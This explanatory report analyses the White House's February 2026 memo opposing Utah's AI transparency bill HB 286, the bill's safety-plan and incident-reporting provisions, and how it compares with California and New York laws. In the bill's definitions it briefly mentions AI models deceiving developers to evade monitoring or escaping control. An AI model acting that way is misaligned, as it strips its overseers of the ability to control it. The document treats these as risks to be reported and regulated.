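# The White House memo of February 2026 against Utah's AI transparency bill, HB 286

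## Federal and state positions on AI law before the memo

On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which handles relations with state, local and tribal governments, sent the majority leader of the Utah Senate a one-sentence memo calling a state bill on artificial intelligence (AI) "unfixable". A Republican had introduced the bill, HB 286, in a Republican-controlled legislature. It would have required large AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans. A House committee had backed it unanimously in January, but neither chamber took a final vote, and the bill failed when the session ended on March 6.

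Both the states and the federal government make law in the United States, and where the two conflict, the Constitution gives federal law priority. When a valid federal law displaces a state law, it is said to preempt it. Preemption usually requires a statute passed by Congress, though a federal agency's regulation can also preempt state law if a statute gave the agency the power to write it. An executive order tells federal departments how to use powers they already have, so it can send government lawyers to court against a state law but cannot repeal that law. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, said in December 2025 that executive orders can't supersede state law but an act of Congress could, according to KSL's *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation*. A memo from a White House office has no legal force, so a legislator can legally ignore it.

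### Utah's earlier AI laws

Utah began regulating private companies' use of AI in 2024 with SB 149, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act. Its champion was Kirk Cullimore, a Republican senator from Sandy, who told a House committee, "In Utah, we believe government should have a light touch." By 2026 he was Senate majority leader, and the White House addressed its memo to him. Under the act, a business is responsible when generative AI it uses deceives a consumer, and it cannot blame the software. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, some licensed workers, such as mental health providers, must disclose at the outset that a person is dealing with AI, while telemarketers must do so only if asked. Violations carry an administrative fine of up to $2,500 and a civil penalty of up to $5,000.

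SB 149 also set up an Office of AI Policy inside the state's consumer protection division. The office runs a "learning lab" that studies new uses of AI and advises legislators on them. Through the lab, a company that worries about breaking the rules can apply for a "regulatory mitigation agreement" if it shows that it has the money to build its product and a plan for finding the product's faults. It then has 12 months to test the product, and if a customer is harmed, it can negotiate a smaller penalty and compensate the customer. Under HB 286, companies would have reported safety incidents to the same office, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026).

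The legislature later restricted deepfakes and required disclosure of AI in health care and some other settings. By the end of 2025, KSL counted Utah among only four states with laws regulating AI across the private sector. SB 149 regulated how businesses used AI models but not how developers built them. Cullimore raised that distinction again each time the federal government tried to limit state AI laws.

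### Two failed attempts in Congress

Congress first tried to block state AI regulation in May 2025, when the House passed President Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill", a budget and tax package of about 1,000 pages that included a ten-year ban. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, said several House members had told his team they did not know the ban was there when they voted, according to KSL's *How Trump's 'big beautiful bill' could wreck Utah's groundbreaking AI laws*. Senators replaced the ban with a requirement that states pause enforcement of their AI laws if they wanted a share of $500 million in AI infrastructure grants. The practical result was likely to be the same, according to KSL's *Some Utah GOP lawmakers push back against federal pause on AI laws*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the provision on national security grounds, arguing that one standard would end "the chaos of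 50 different state laws" and keep the country ahead of its adversaries.

Rep. Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican from Herriman who would later sponsor HB 286, wrote a letter dated June 6 asking Utah's US senators, Mike Lee and John Curtis, to get the moratorium removed from the bill. Sixty-two members of the 104-seat legislature, from both parties, signed it. FOX 13 News' *Utah lawmakers break with Trump, oppose AI moratorium in 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported that House Speaker Mike Schultz was among them. Fiefia argued in the letter that a blanket moratorium would "undermine state sovereignty" and halt states' work with industry. On KSL NewsRadio's *Inside Sources* (2025), he granted that the race with China was a valid concern but called it an "excuse" for a freeze when Congress could build a framework instead. Utah's attorney general, Derek Brown, had already joined a similar protest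 by attorneys general from 40 states.

Cullimore also signed Fiefia's letter, but his objection was narrower. He understood the moratorium as an effort to stop "foundational regulations", meaning state limits on the kind of technology AI companies may develop. Utah had no such laws, and he objected that the moratorium was worded broadly enough to cover the state's existing AI laws. If Congress wanted to attach conditions only to foundational regulation, he told KSL, "I think that'd be appropriate."

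Republicans in Washington were also divided. Sen. Ted Cruz of Texas supported the moratorium, while Sen. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee voted to remove it to protect existing state laws, according to Route Fifty's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026). Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, sponsored the amendment to remove it. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, and Trump signed the package without the moratorium three days later. The vote was a defeat for White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, who had both backed the moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

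Sacks tried again in November, working with House Majority Leader Steve Scalise to put preemption into the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) cites people familiar with the talks as saying the purpose was to head off new rules in New York and California. On December 2 Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, and negotiators left it out of the final text despite Trump's support, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

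### The December order

A draft executive order on state AI laws had leaked on November 20. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), the White House then apparently set it aside while Congress made its second attempt. Trump signed the order on December 11. He based it, as published in the Federal Register under the title *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on the claim that American companies cannot win a technological race under a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". He called for working with Congress on a "minimally burdensome" national standard and for action against the most onerous state laws until one existed. The only state law he singled out was a Colorado ban on "algorithmic discrimination".

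The order has four main tools:

- The attorney general was to create an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, with the sole job of challenging state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department was to publish, within 90 days, an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws.
- States with laws on that list were to lose access to part of their remaining money from a federal program that extends high-speed internet service.
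- Two presidential advisers were to draft a proposal to Congress for a statute preempting conflicting state laws, though not otherwise lawful state laws on child safety.

The child-safety exception became important in Utah because Fiefia presented HB 286 as a bill to protect children. The exception limits only what the advisers may propose to Congress.

One of those two advisers was Sacks, whom Trump had chosen in December 2024 as White House "AI and crypto czar." Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024) described him as one of Trump's most prominent supporters and fundraisers in Silicon Valley. The order gave whoever held that post a consulting role when the Justice Department chose its targets and the Commerce Department compiled its list. An NPR reporter told KUER that Sacks had repeatedly said on X that differing state rules would be too onerous for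 the industry. He held the post throughout the dispute over HB 286 and left in late March 2026 after reaching the 130-day limit for special government employees (Mitchell, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, 2026).

Two Utah Republicans responded differently to the order. Fiefia called it "an overreaching act" that disregarded the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. He said he would accept a single national framework if Congress debated and passed it. Cullimore disliked orders that act as legislation, but he was less worried. He told Cabrera (2025), for *What Utah leaders say about Trump’s preemption on AI state regulations*, that he thought Trump was "looking more at California, Colorado, New York", states that wanted to regulate the models themselves. He thought Utah could still regulate how AI interacts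 with consumers, and the order's exceptions greatly reduced his concerns.

HB 286 did not fit that scheme well. Its stated aims included the safety of children, which Cullimore thought the order left to the states. But it imposed duties on the companies that develop the most powerful models, and a transparency law for those companies looked more like California's approach than like SB 149. Utah Republicans could reasonably disagree about whether requiring a company to publish a safety plan counts as regulating its models or only as requiring disclosure.

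### The Utah officials

Fiefia, the son of Tongan immigrants, worked in sales at Google and rose to manage a team that helped companies use an early Google AI model. The experience convinced him that large technology firms were "worried about making money, not doing right for the human race", he told the Associated Press in a profile published as Butler Eagle's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI, a Utah Republican disagrees* (2026). He now works for a Utah cloud computing and AI company and co-chairs a national task force on state AI policy. In 2026 he was running for the state Senate against the sitting Republican, Daniel McCay.

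House bills in Utah need a Senate sponsor, and HB 286's was Sen. Michael McKell, the assistant majority whip. He was part of the same Republican leadership team as Cullimore. In the House, Schultz was speaker and Casey Snider was majority leader.

At an AI summit on December 2, 2025, Governor Cox said that government should not tell technology companies how to develop AI but had to step in when their products reached children (Cabrera, 2025, *‘States must act’*). Before Trump signed the December order, Cox posted that he would have preferred an order "focused on human flourishing" that let states protect families.

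### How a bill moves through the Utah Legislature

Utah's legislators meet in general session for 45 days a year. The 2026 session ran from January 20 to March 6. Members filed a record 1,015 bills and passed 541, according to *2026 Utah Legislature ends with feelings of one long ‘Groundhog Day’* (McKellar, Cabrera and colleagues, 2026). Nearly half of all bills failed, so the failure of one is not by itself a sign of outside pressure.

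A new House bill goes first to the House Rules Committee, which can send it to a standing committee or hold it. The standing committee debates it, usually hears from the public, and may amend it, shelve it or recommend it to the full House. A recommended bill then waits on a calendar for its third reading, when members debate and vote. If it passes, it goes through committee and floor again in the Senate. Each chamber must pass it by a majority of all members, not just those present, which means 38 votes in the 75-seat House and 15 in the 29-seat Senate. The governor has 20 days from the end of the session to sign or veto a bill, and one he leaves unsigned becomes law, according to a guide by the Utah Office of Legislative Research and General Counsel (2014). Most bills that fail do so in a rules committee or a standing committee, according to the Sutherland Institute's *Civics of the Utah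 State Legislature part 3*. HB 286 cleared both committees in the first eight days of the session and stopped later on the House floor.

To "circle" a bill is to hold it in place on the calendar without a vote. Under the Utah Legislature's *House Rules*, circling or uncircling a bill takes a majority. Only the bill's chief House sponsor, or the representative a Senate sponsor has picked to handle the bill in the House, can move to uncircle it. To uncircle HB 286, Fiefia therefore had to make the motion and win the vote. A bill can also be held in the Rules Committee. Any representative may move to lift it from there unless a standing committee has tabled it. That motion needs a majority of those present, or two-thirds in the last three days of the session.

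The other term is "strike the enacting clause". Every Utah bill must contain a line beginning "Be it enacted by the Legislature", and a bill cannot become law without it. During the session, 38 representatives can permanently kill a bill by voting to strike the clause, although anyone may introduce an identical bill. The same entry also appears as bookkeeping at the end of a session. Plural Policy, a site that tracks state legislation, lists a 2025 Senate bill that had passed both chambers but still needed senators to accept the House's changes when the session ended. Its last entries show the Senate striking the enacting clause and filing the bill. Such an entry on the final night is therefore not evidence that a majority opposed the bill.

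## The memo and the private conversations around it

The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' *Opposition to Utah HB 286*, dated February 12, 2026, contains one sentence apart from its heading. In it, the office says it is "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and calls it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda."

The memo is unsigned and has no recipient line. The office did not object to any particular clause of the bill, cite a law or propose an amendment. It also did not mention the December order, child safety, lawsuits or federal money, or explain what it meant by the "AI Agenda". KUER connected the memo with the December order, while an NPR reporter it interviewed pointed to the administration's AI Action Plan of summer 2025, which she said puts deregulation first.

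The most important word is "unfixable". A sponsor who learns that the White House dislikes a bill would normally ask what changes would help, but the office had ruled that question out in advance. This explains why it proposed no amendments. It doesn't explain why the office gave no reasons, since an official who considers a bill beyond repair can still say what is wrong with it.

### Date and first publication

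The memo became public on Sunday, February 15, when the Washington news site Axios, which had obtained a copy, published *Scoop*. The weekly AI newsletter Transformer, in *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill*, and the conservative news site The Daily Signal both credit Axios with the first report. The Daily Signal later obtained the memo itself and quoted the same sentence word for word, and NPR posted a copy online, so Axios is not the only source for the wording. In the replies these outlets printed, the White House did not dispute that the memo is genuine.

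Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update*, a law firm's newsletter, gives February 15 as the date the office sent the memo. The memo itself is dated February 12, and Axios and KUER both give that date. The newsletter cites only "multiple news reports", and the Axios story appeared on February 15, so Mintz probably mistook the publication date for the date the memo was sent.

### The recipient

Reports differ on who received the memo, and the copy that NPR posted names no recipient. Axios reported that it went to Cullimore. The Associated Press' *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) says the administration sent a letter to the Senate, while NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* refers to a memo "sent to Fiefia". In April, Axios' own *Scoop* (2026) on similar bills in Nebraska and Tennessee referred only to a letter to "Utah officials".

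Later articles that name Cullimore add little. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), published in November, relies on The Next Web (2026) for Cullimore's name, and The Next Web's April article closely follows Axios's wording. Both articles say the bill died in the Senate, although it never left the House.

The different accounts may be compatible. A memo with no addressee is easy to pass to several people, and Axios may have seen a covering message that is missing from NPR's copy. Neither Cullimore's office nor the White House answered Axios's requests for comment. Cullimore probably received the memo, but the evidence for this is Axios's report, which the Associated Press partly supports.

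If the White House did choose Cullimore, it chose a leader who already had doubts about the bill. In January he told Deseret News (2026) that HB 286 could "conflict with the intent of the executive order", and he raised his usual objection to state rules on how companies build models. But he treated the bill as one that legislators could repair, three weeks before the White House called it unfixable.

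Senate leaders also told Deseret News in January that the White House had "backed away" from challenging Utah's approach in court. If the memo reached Cullimore, it was a warning that the White House would treat a new bill aimed at AI developers differently. It would also have reached Senate leadership before the House had voted on the bill.

### How the White House usually comments on bills

The White House often tells Congress its view of a bill in a Statement of Administration Policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Statements of Administration Policy* describes a standard layout that gives the bill's title, sponsor and number of cosponsors, followed by the administration's views. A statement may also include a veto threat. Most went to the speaker of the House or the Senate majority leader when a bill first reached the floor, according to *Introduction to SAPs*, which accompanies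 a collection of the statements. For bills still in committee, the White House sent what officials called "letters", which went through the same internal clearance.

The White House issued one of these statements on February 11, the day before it wrote the Utah memo. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) backed the SAVE America Act, a federal bill on voter registration. It named the chamber and the bill, stated its position and then gave reasons, including what it called loopholes in the existing registration law.

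A statement on the annual defense bill is a closer comparison because it contains objections. The White House (2026) opposed "excessive reporting requirements" in section 131, which concerned a new battleship program, and expected to work with Congress on its concerns before the bill reached the president. Members of Congress who read the statement knew which section to change. HB 286 also contained reporting requirements, for AI companies, and a similar objection to one of them would have given Fiefia something to amend.

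The comparison with a Statement of Administration Policy is limited because such a statement gets much of its force from the president's veto, and the president can't veto a state bill. The White House also uses these statements in its dealings with Congress, and a memo to a state need not follow their form. Axios found it unusual that the White House had intervened in a state's affairs without giving a legal rationale. PYMNTS's *White House Pressures GOP-led States to Back Off AI Regulations* (2026), a trade-press summary of a Wall Street Journal report, also calls formal opposition to a state bill an "unusual step".

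The Office of Intergovernmental Affairs was more specific about a Missouri bill on liability for harm from AI systems. In April the office's director, Alex Meyer, discussed the bill with its sponsor, Republican Sen. Joe Nicola. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, Nicola said Meyer had called the bill overly broad and some of its penalties "a bit steep". Nicola was soon working on an eleventh version to meet the objections. Because Nicola had made the call himself and Meyer gave his objections orally, the conversation is more fairly compared with what officials told Fiefia in private than with the memo.

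### The private conversations

Most of what is known about those conversations comes from one unnamed person. Axios cited "sources" for its general claim that the White House was pressing a Utah Republican to abandon the bill, but it took the details from a single source "citing conversations with the White House". The source said White House officials had spoken with Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks and urged him not to move the bill forward, but had offered no specific changes that could make it acceptable. According to the source, one official said there was "nothing Fiefia can do" to make him happy.

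If the two weeks are counted back from the article, the talks began about February 1, close to when the bill stalled on the House floor. The Next Web gave a slightly different period, the two weeks before the memo, and stated the whole account as fact without mentioning a source. The story's appearance in several places does not make it better confirmed, because the repeated accounts add no new witness.

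Only Fiefia and the officials who spoke with him were certain to know what they said to each other. Axios attributed its source's knowledge to conversations with the White House, which may not have been the ones with Fiefia. The source may have heard the official's remark directly or learned of it from someone else. Axios did not disclose the source's employer or position on the bill. An ally of Fiefia would have had reason to make the White House look unreasonable, while someone close to the administration might have wanted legislators in other states to know that it would not bargain.

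Fiefia confirmed part of the account on the record. He told Axios that he appreciated the White House's "engagement" but that "we did not fully align on the path forward", which implies that the two sides had talked. After the bill failed, he told NPR that the memo was not a "huge shocker" because he had already been hearing the administration's concerns.

His political interests could have biased his accounts. In February he still hoped to pass the bill and was running in a Republican primary, so he had reason to sound friendly toward a Republican White House. After the bill failed, he had reason to blame the administration. But he described contact with the White House both times, and he was in a better position to know than almost anyone else, so the claim that officials raised concerns with him before the memo is well supported.

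Fiefia did not say in either statement that officials had asked him to drop the bill. In the week the story broke, he told KUER that he did not read the memo as an attempt to "shut this down" and that he saw a "future partnership" in it. That reading is hard to reconcile with the memo's word "unfixable", and his wish to keep the bill alive probably influenced it. By April he was telling Republican activists that the administration wanted "zero regulations on AI". This change in tone makes his February remark weak evidence against the account given by Axios's source, but it does not confirm that account.

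The claim that officials offered no amendments has somewhat better support, because the memo contains none and calls the bill unfixable. ParentsRISE!, a group of parents who campaign for online safety, made the same complaint in a letter to Utah's leaders (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). Anyone who had read the memo could have made that complaint, so the letter is not separate evidence about the talks. The memo and the unnamed source may not be fully independent either, because Axios did not say who supplied its copy of the memo, and it could have been the same person.

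Two other Utah Republicans mentioned national security, which does not appear in the memo. On February 17 Sen. Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, told KUER that the White House had expressed national security concerns, but he did not explain them when asked. House Speaker Mike Schultz told reporters the same week that he could understand some of the administration's concerns, and he also mentioned national security, according to Cabrera. The two men seem to have heard of the concern outside the memo, possibly from officials, colleagues or the administration's earlier public arguments.

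McKell's remark is useful because he had agreed to carry the bill in the Senate and had no obvious reason to invent an objection to it. But both men spoke after Axios published its story, and neither is on record saying who in the White House raised the concern, or when. Their remarks suggest that legislators heard the administration's case by some route besides the memo, but do not show that officials pressed Fiefia during the two weeks Axios's source described.

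The White House has given only general answers. An official speaking on background told NPR that the White House had never told a state it could not enact child safety protections, but did not comment specifically on the memo. When The Daily Signal asked about similar pressure in Florida, an official said the White House supported AI regulation that protects minors and called any reporting otherwise "fatally flawed". In April, a person familiar with the contacts in Nebraska and Tennessee told Axios that the AI bills there had come up in broader talks about the president's priorities. A White House official described the contacts with states to the Wall Street Journal as routine coordination, according to PYMNTS.

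It is also unknown who spoke to Fiefia. Transformer wrote that David Sacks was "thought to be" leading the intervention but gave no source. According to PYMNTS, The Wall Street Journal reported that the Office of Intergovernmental Affairs and senior advisers helped lead the contacts with states. Meyer's call with the Missouri senator shows that Meyer handled AI bills in April, but not that he was the official in the Utah conversations whom nothing could satisfy.

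Axios's unnamed source is the only evidence for the several conversations over two weeks, the direct request to stop the bill and the official's remark. Of these, the request is the most plausible, because a White House office that considered the bill beyond repair had little else to ask for. Two pieces of evidence don't depend on the source: the memo, in which the office declared its total opposition, and Fiefia's statement that he had heard the administration's concerns before he saw the memo. Neither Fiefia, in his statements to Axios, KUER and NPR, nor Axios's source described a threat to sue Utah or to withhold federal money.

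## What HB 286 would have required

The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs did not name any clause it disliked, so the text of HB 286 is the best evidence of what the administration opposed. Fiefia's original bill was dated January 19. On January 27 a House committee recommended replacing it with a revised version, known as the first substitute, according to a committee report from the Utah House of Representatives (2026). The Better Utah Institute's bill tracker still lists that substitute as the current version, so it was the one before the House when the White House wrote its memo.

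The substitute version of HB 286, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have required large AI companies to write, publish and follow their own safety plans and to report serious incidents to the state. It set no technical standards for AI models and would not have let any state agency block a model's release. Most AI companies had already promised to write such plans, but Utah did not require them to, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. The Secure AI Project, a San Francisco advocacy group, helped shape the bill, according to TechBuzz News (2026).

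### Companies and chatbots

Most of the bill's definitions depend on how much computing power a company uses to train a model. A "foundation model" is an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output, and can be adapted to many tasks. It counts as a "frontier model" if its training took at least 10^26 computing operations. Later rounds of training on the same model count toward the total.

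A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model with that much computing power. Universities are exempt when they work on frontier models only for academic research. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had at least $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large technology company therefore could not avoid the threshold by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

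The bill's definitions do not limit it to companies that operate in Utah, although TechBuzz News described it as covering the largest AI companies "operating in Utah". New York's law on frontier models, by contrast, applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in that state.

The child-safety duties apply to a "covered chatbot", a service that lets ordinary people converse with a foundation model and get humanlike responses. The service must have at least 1 million monthly active users, and minors must be foreseeably likely to use it. The million users need not be minors or live in Utah. The chatbot doesn't have to run on a frontier model, so a large frontier developer could not avoid these duties by running its chatbot on a smaller one.

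### Catastrophic risk and child safety risk

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. The harm also has to come about in one of three ways:

- The model helps someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
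- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

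A "child safety risk" has a much lower threshold, because harm to one child is enough. It is a material and foreseeable risk that a developer's covered chatbot will behave toward a minor in a way that, in a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, bodily injury (including self-harm) or severe emotional distress. The comparison with a human avoids the difficulty of proving what a chatbot intended, because a court would instead ask how it would judge a person who had sent the child the same messages.

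The risk must come from a chatbot that the developer itself operates. If another company built a companion app on the developer's model, the app would fall outside the definition.

### Safety plans and risk summaries

HB 286 would have required every large frontier developer to publish a "public safety plan" for catastrophic risks on its website. The plan had to cover ten subjects in detail. Four were how the company applies national and international standards, how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the risks it finds, and how it considers those risks before releasing a model or using it widely in-house. The other six were the company's use of outside assessors, protection of unreleased "model weights", incident response, internal governance, updates to the plan, and risks from the company's own use of its models. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in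 training, which a thief could copy to obtain the model.

HB 286 would have required a company to publish its plan, "implement" it and "comply with" it. A company that published a good plan and then ignored it would have broken the law, so the bill was stricter than the word "transparency" in its title suggests. But each company would still have decided what to promise. One that feared penalties could have kept its promises modest, although the requirement for detail would have limited how vague they could be.

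Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, an article critical of the White House, calls the bill "light-touch" because companies only have to follow rules they set for themselves. That is mostly right, but the plan must explain how the company uses third parties to assess its risks, so a company that used none would have trouble complying.

A large frontier developer that operates a covered chatbot must also publish and follow a "child protection plan". The plan must cover seven subjects, mostly the same as those in the public safety plan: standards, risk assessment, ways of reducing risk, outside assessors, updates, incident response and governance. It does not have to cover cybersecurity or the company's internal use of its models. A company that materially changes either plan has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

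Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, the company would have had to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its plan. It would have had to do the same for child safety risks before putting a new or substantially modified foundation model into a covered chatbot. No official would have had to approve the summaries before release.

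The bill also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements, including by omission, about catastrophic and child safety risks or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they are following their plans. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. A company may black out trade secrets, national security information, and other sensitive material in published documents, but it must keep the full versions for five years.

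### Incident reports

A large frontier developer must report both child safety incidents and "critical safety incidents" to Utah's Office of AI Policy within 15 days of discovering them. A child safety incident is harmful behavior by a covered chatbot toward a minor, under the same comparison with a human. Any of these is a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, or the weights get out by accident.
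- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury or shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

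HB 286 would have given a company 24 hours to tell a law enforcement or public safety agency about a critical safety incident that created an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The 24-hour rule did not cover child safety incidents. A company that discovered its chatbot encouraging a teenager to commit suicide would have had 15 days to report it, even if the danger were immediate. The gap is surprising because Fiefia presented HB 286 as a child-protection bill. However, a company could have promised a faster response in its own child protection plan, and would then have had to keep that promise.

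Large frontier developers would also have had to send the office a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models at least every three months, unless the office agreed to another schedule. The state would have learned of some risks before a model reached the public. The office could have passed reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and could have set up alternative procedures if the federal government introduced equivalent reporting rules. Starting in November 2027, it would have given legislators an annual report with anonymous totals and recommendations for changing the law.

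### Whistleblower protection

HB 286 would have barred frontier developers, large or small, from firing, threatening or otherwise punishing an employee for reporting a safety concern through the company's internal process or to the Office of AI Policy. It would also have banned contracts that prevent such reports. An employee reporting to the office would have had to do so in writing and to reasonably believe that the conduct violated the transparency rules or posed a specific and substantial threat to public health or safety, or to a minor. The office would generally have had to keep the employee's identity secret.

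HB 286 would also have required large frontier developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting process and give monthly updates to any employee who made a report. Developers would have had to share the reports and their responses with directors and officers at least once a quarter, but would not have had to share a report with a director or officer accused in it.

Employees who suffer retaliation can sue. To win, an employee must prove that the report was more likely than not the reason for the company's action. A court can then order the company to give the job back, pay twice the lost wages with interest, and cover damages and legal costs. An employee who knowingly or recklessly made a false report gets no protection and may have to pay the company's legal costs.

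The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) praised HB 286 for not giving trial lawyers "a private right of action", meaning a right for private parties to sue. The article is correct that parents and other members of the public could not sue under the bill over a missing plan or a late report, but it overlooks the employees' right to sue.

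### Penalties

A large frontier developer that broke the rules on plans, summaries, statements or incident reports would have faced a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The attorney general would have had to sue to collect it. These penalties would not have applied to the whistleblower rules, which employees would have enforced through their own lawsuits.

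Some press accounts misreported the penalty cap. PYMNTS described the bill as "capping penalties at $1 million", and the web address of PPC Land's *White House moves to kill Utah's AI safety bill* contains the phrase "1m penalty cap". That figure is correct only for a first violation. TechBuzz News had reported both amounts correctly in January, before the White House memo.

If HB 286 had taken effect on May 6, 2026, as written, a company that discovered a child safety incident on June 1 would have had to report it to the Office of AI Policy by June 16 and respond as its published child protection plan described. This example assumes the company had trained a frontier model, had $2 billion in revenue the year before, and ran a chatbot with 5 million monthly users, many of them teenagers.

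Suppose the company misses the deadline. The attorney general sues and also proves that the company never published a child protection plan and made misleading statements about its chatbot's risks to children. If the court counts three violations and imposes the maximum for each, the company owes $1 million for one and $3 million for each of the other two. The $7 million total is 0.35 percent of its annual revenue. The bill has no rule for counting violations, such as whether each day without a plan is a new one, so the possible total for a longer series of failures is unclear.

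A frontier developer with $100 million in revenue would have had far fewer duties than a large frontier developer. It would not have had to publish plans or risk summaries, report incidents or run an internal reporting process. It would still have been barred from misleading the public about catastrophic or child safety risks, and from retaliating against employees who used the bill's reporting channels. Employees could have sued over retaliation, but the state could not have fined the company under HB 286, even for deliberately misleading the public, because the penalty clause applied only to large frontier developers.

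News summaries often blurred this distinction. Axios wrote that the bill would make "frontier AI companies" publish plans, which is too broad, while TechBuzz News wrote that the bill applied only to large frontier developers, which is slightly too narrow.

### What the substitute changed

The substitute changed almost nothing for AI companies. It kept the definitions, duties, deadlines and maximum penalties of the original bill, which was also titled *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026). It mainly added a special state account for penalty money, which legislators could use to fund the attorney general's investigations and lawsuits. It also listed McKell as Senate sponsor and corrected the name that other clauses used for one part of the bill.

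The new account changed the estimated cost to the state. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026) estimated that the original bill would cost the Department of Commerce $54,800 once and then $208,000 a year, with any penalties going to the state's general fund. For the substitute, the Legislature's *Fiscal Note 1st Sub. H.B. 286 (Buff)* (2026) lowered the department's estimated yearly cost to $105,000 and added $122,700 a year for the attorney general's office, to be paid from the new account. This raised the estimated yearly total to $227,700.

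The analysts also assumed that one first-time violation each year would bring the state $1 million, more than enough to cover the costs. They gave no evidence that a violation was likely each year. If every company obeyed the law, the account would receive no penalty money, and legislators would have to fund enforcement another way. In both notes, the analysts expected a "medium increase in the regulatory burden" for Utah residents or businesses.

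### Comparison with California and New York

Utah would not have been the first state to regulate frontier developers. California's governor signed a similar law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), on September 29, 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that legislators then had to pass as a separate amendment, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Legislators introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, and the governor signed it on March 27, three weeks after Utah's session ended. The amended text is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

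| | HB 286 (first substitute) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Failed March 6, 2026 | Signed September 29, 2025 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Plan for catastrophic risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Child protection plan | Yes | No | No |
| Who must report critical safety incidents | Large frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
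| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if someone dies or is injured | Reportable if someone dies or is injured |
| Whistleblower protection | All employees of frontier developers | Employees who handle safety risks | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

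HB 286 closely follows California's SB 53 on catastrophic risks. Utah's public safety plan covers the same ten subjects as SB 53, often in the same words, and New York's RAISE Act also covers all ten. All three use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, apart from trivial differences such as "at least" in Utah's bill and "greater than" in the other two.

The main requirement HB 286 added to those in the California and New York laws was the child protection plan. Utah's bill also required risk summaries for chatbots and reports of child safety incidents, which those laws did not. Model Republic concluded that child safety was the main area where HB 286 went beyond California's SB 53. Without these additions, the bill would have been close to a copy of SB 53, which was already law.

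Model Republic described the other details of HB 286 and SB 53 as largely the same, but HB 286 defined a critical safety incident more broadly. If hackers stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would have had to tell Utah even if nobody had been hurt. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft led to death or bodily injury. For a company worried about disclosing security failures, this difference could matter more than the child protection plan.

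Model Republic called Utah's whistleblower rules broader than California's, which is true of the employees they cover. SB 53's special protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, although California's general whistleblower law protects others too. But California makes it easier for an employee to win. Under a rule that HB 286 lacks, once the employee shows that a report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

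In other ways HB 286 was milder than the laws it resembled. California requires a frontier developer with $100 million in revenue to report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about each new model. HB 286 would have imposed neither duty on a developer of that size. New York goes further, requiring large developers to file a statement with the state every two years identifying their major owners, and to pay a share of the program's running costs. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day.

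## The reasons given for opposing the bill

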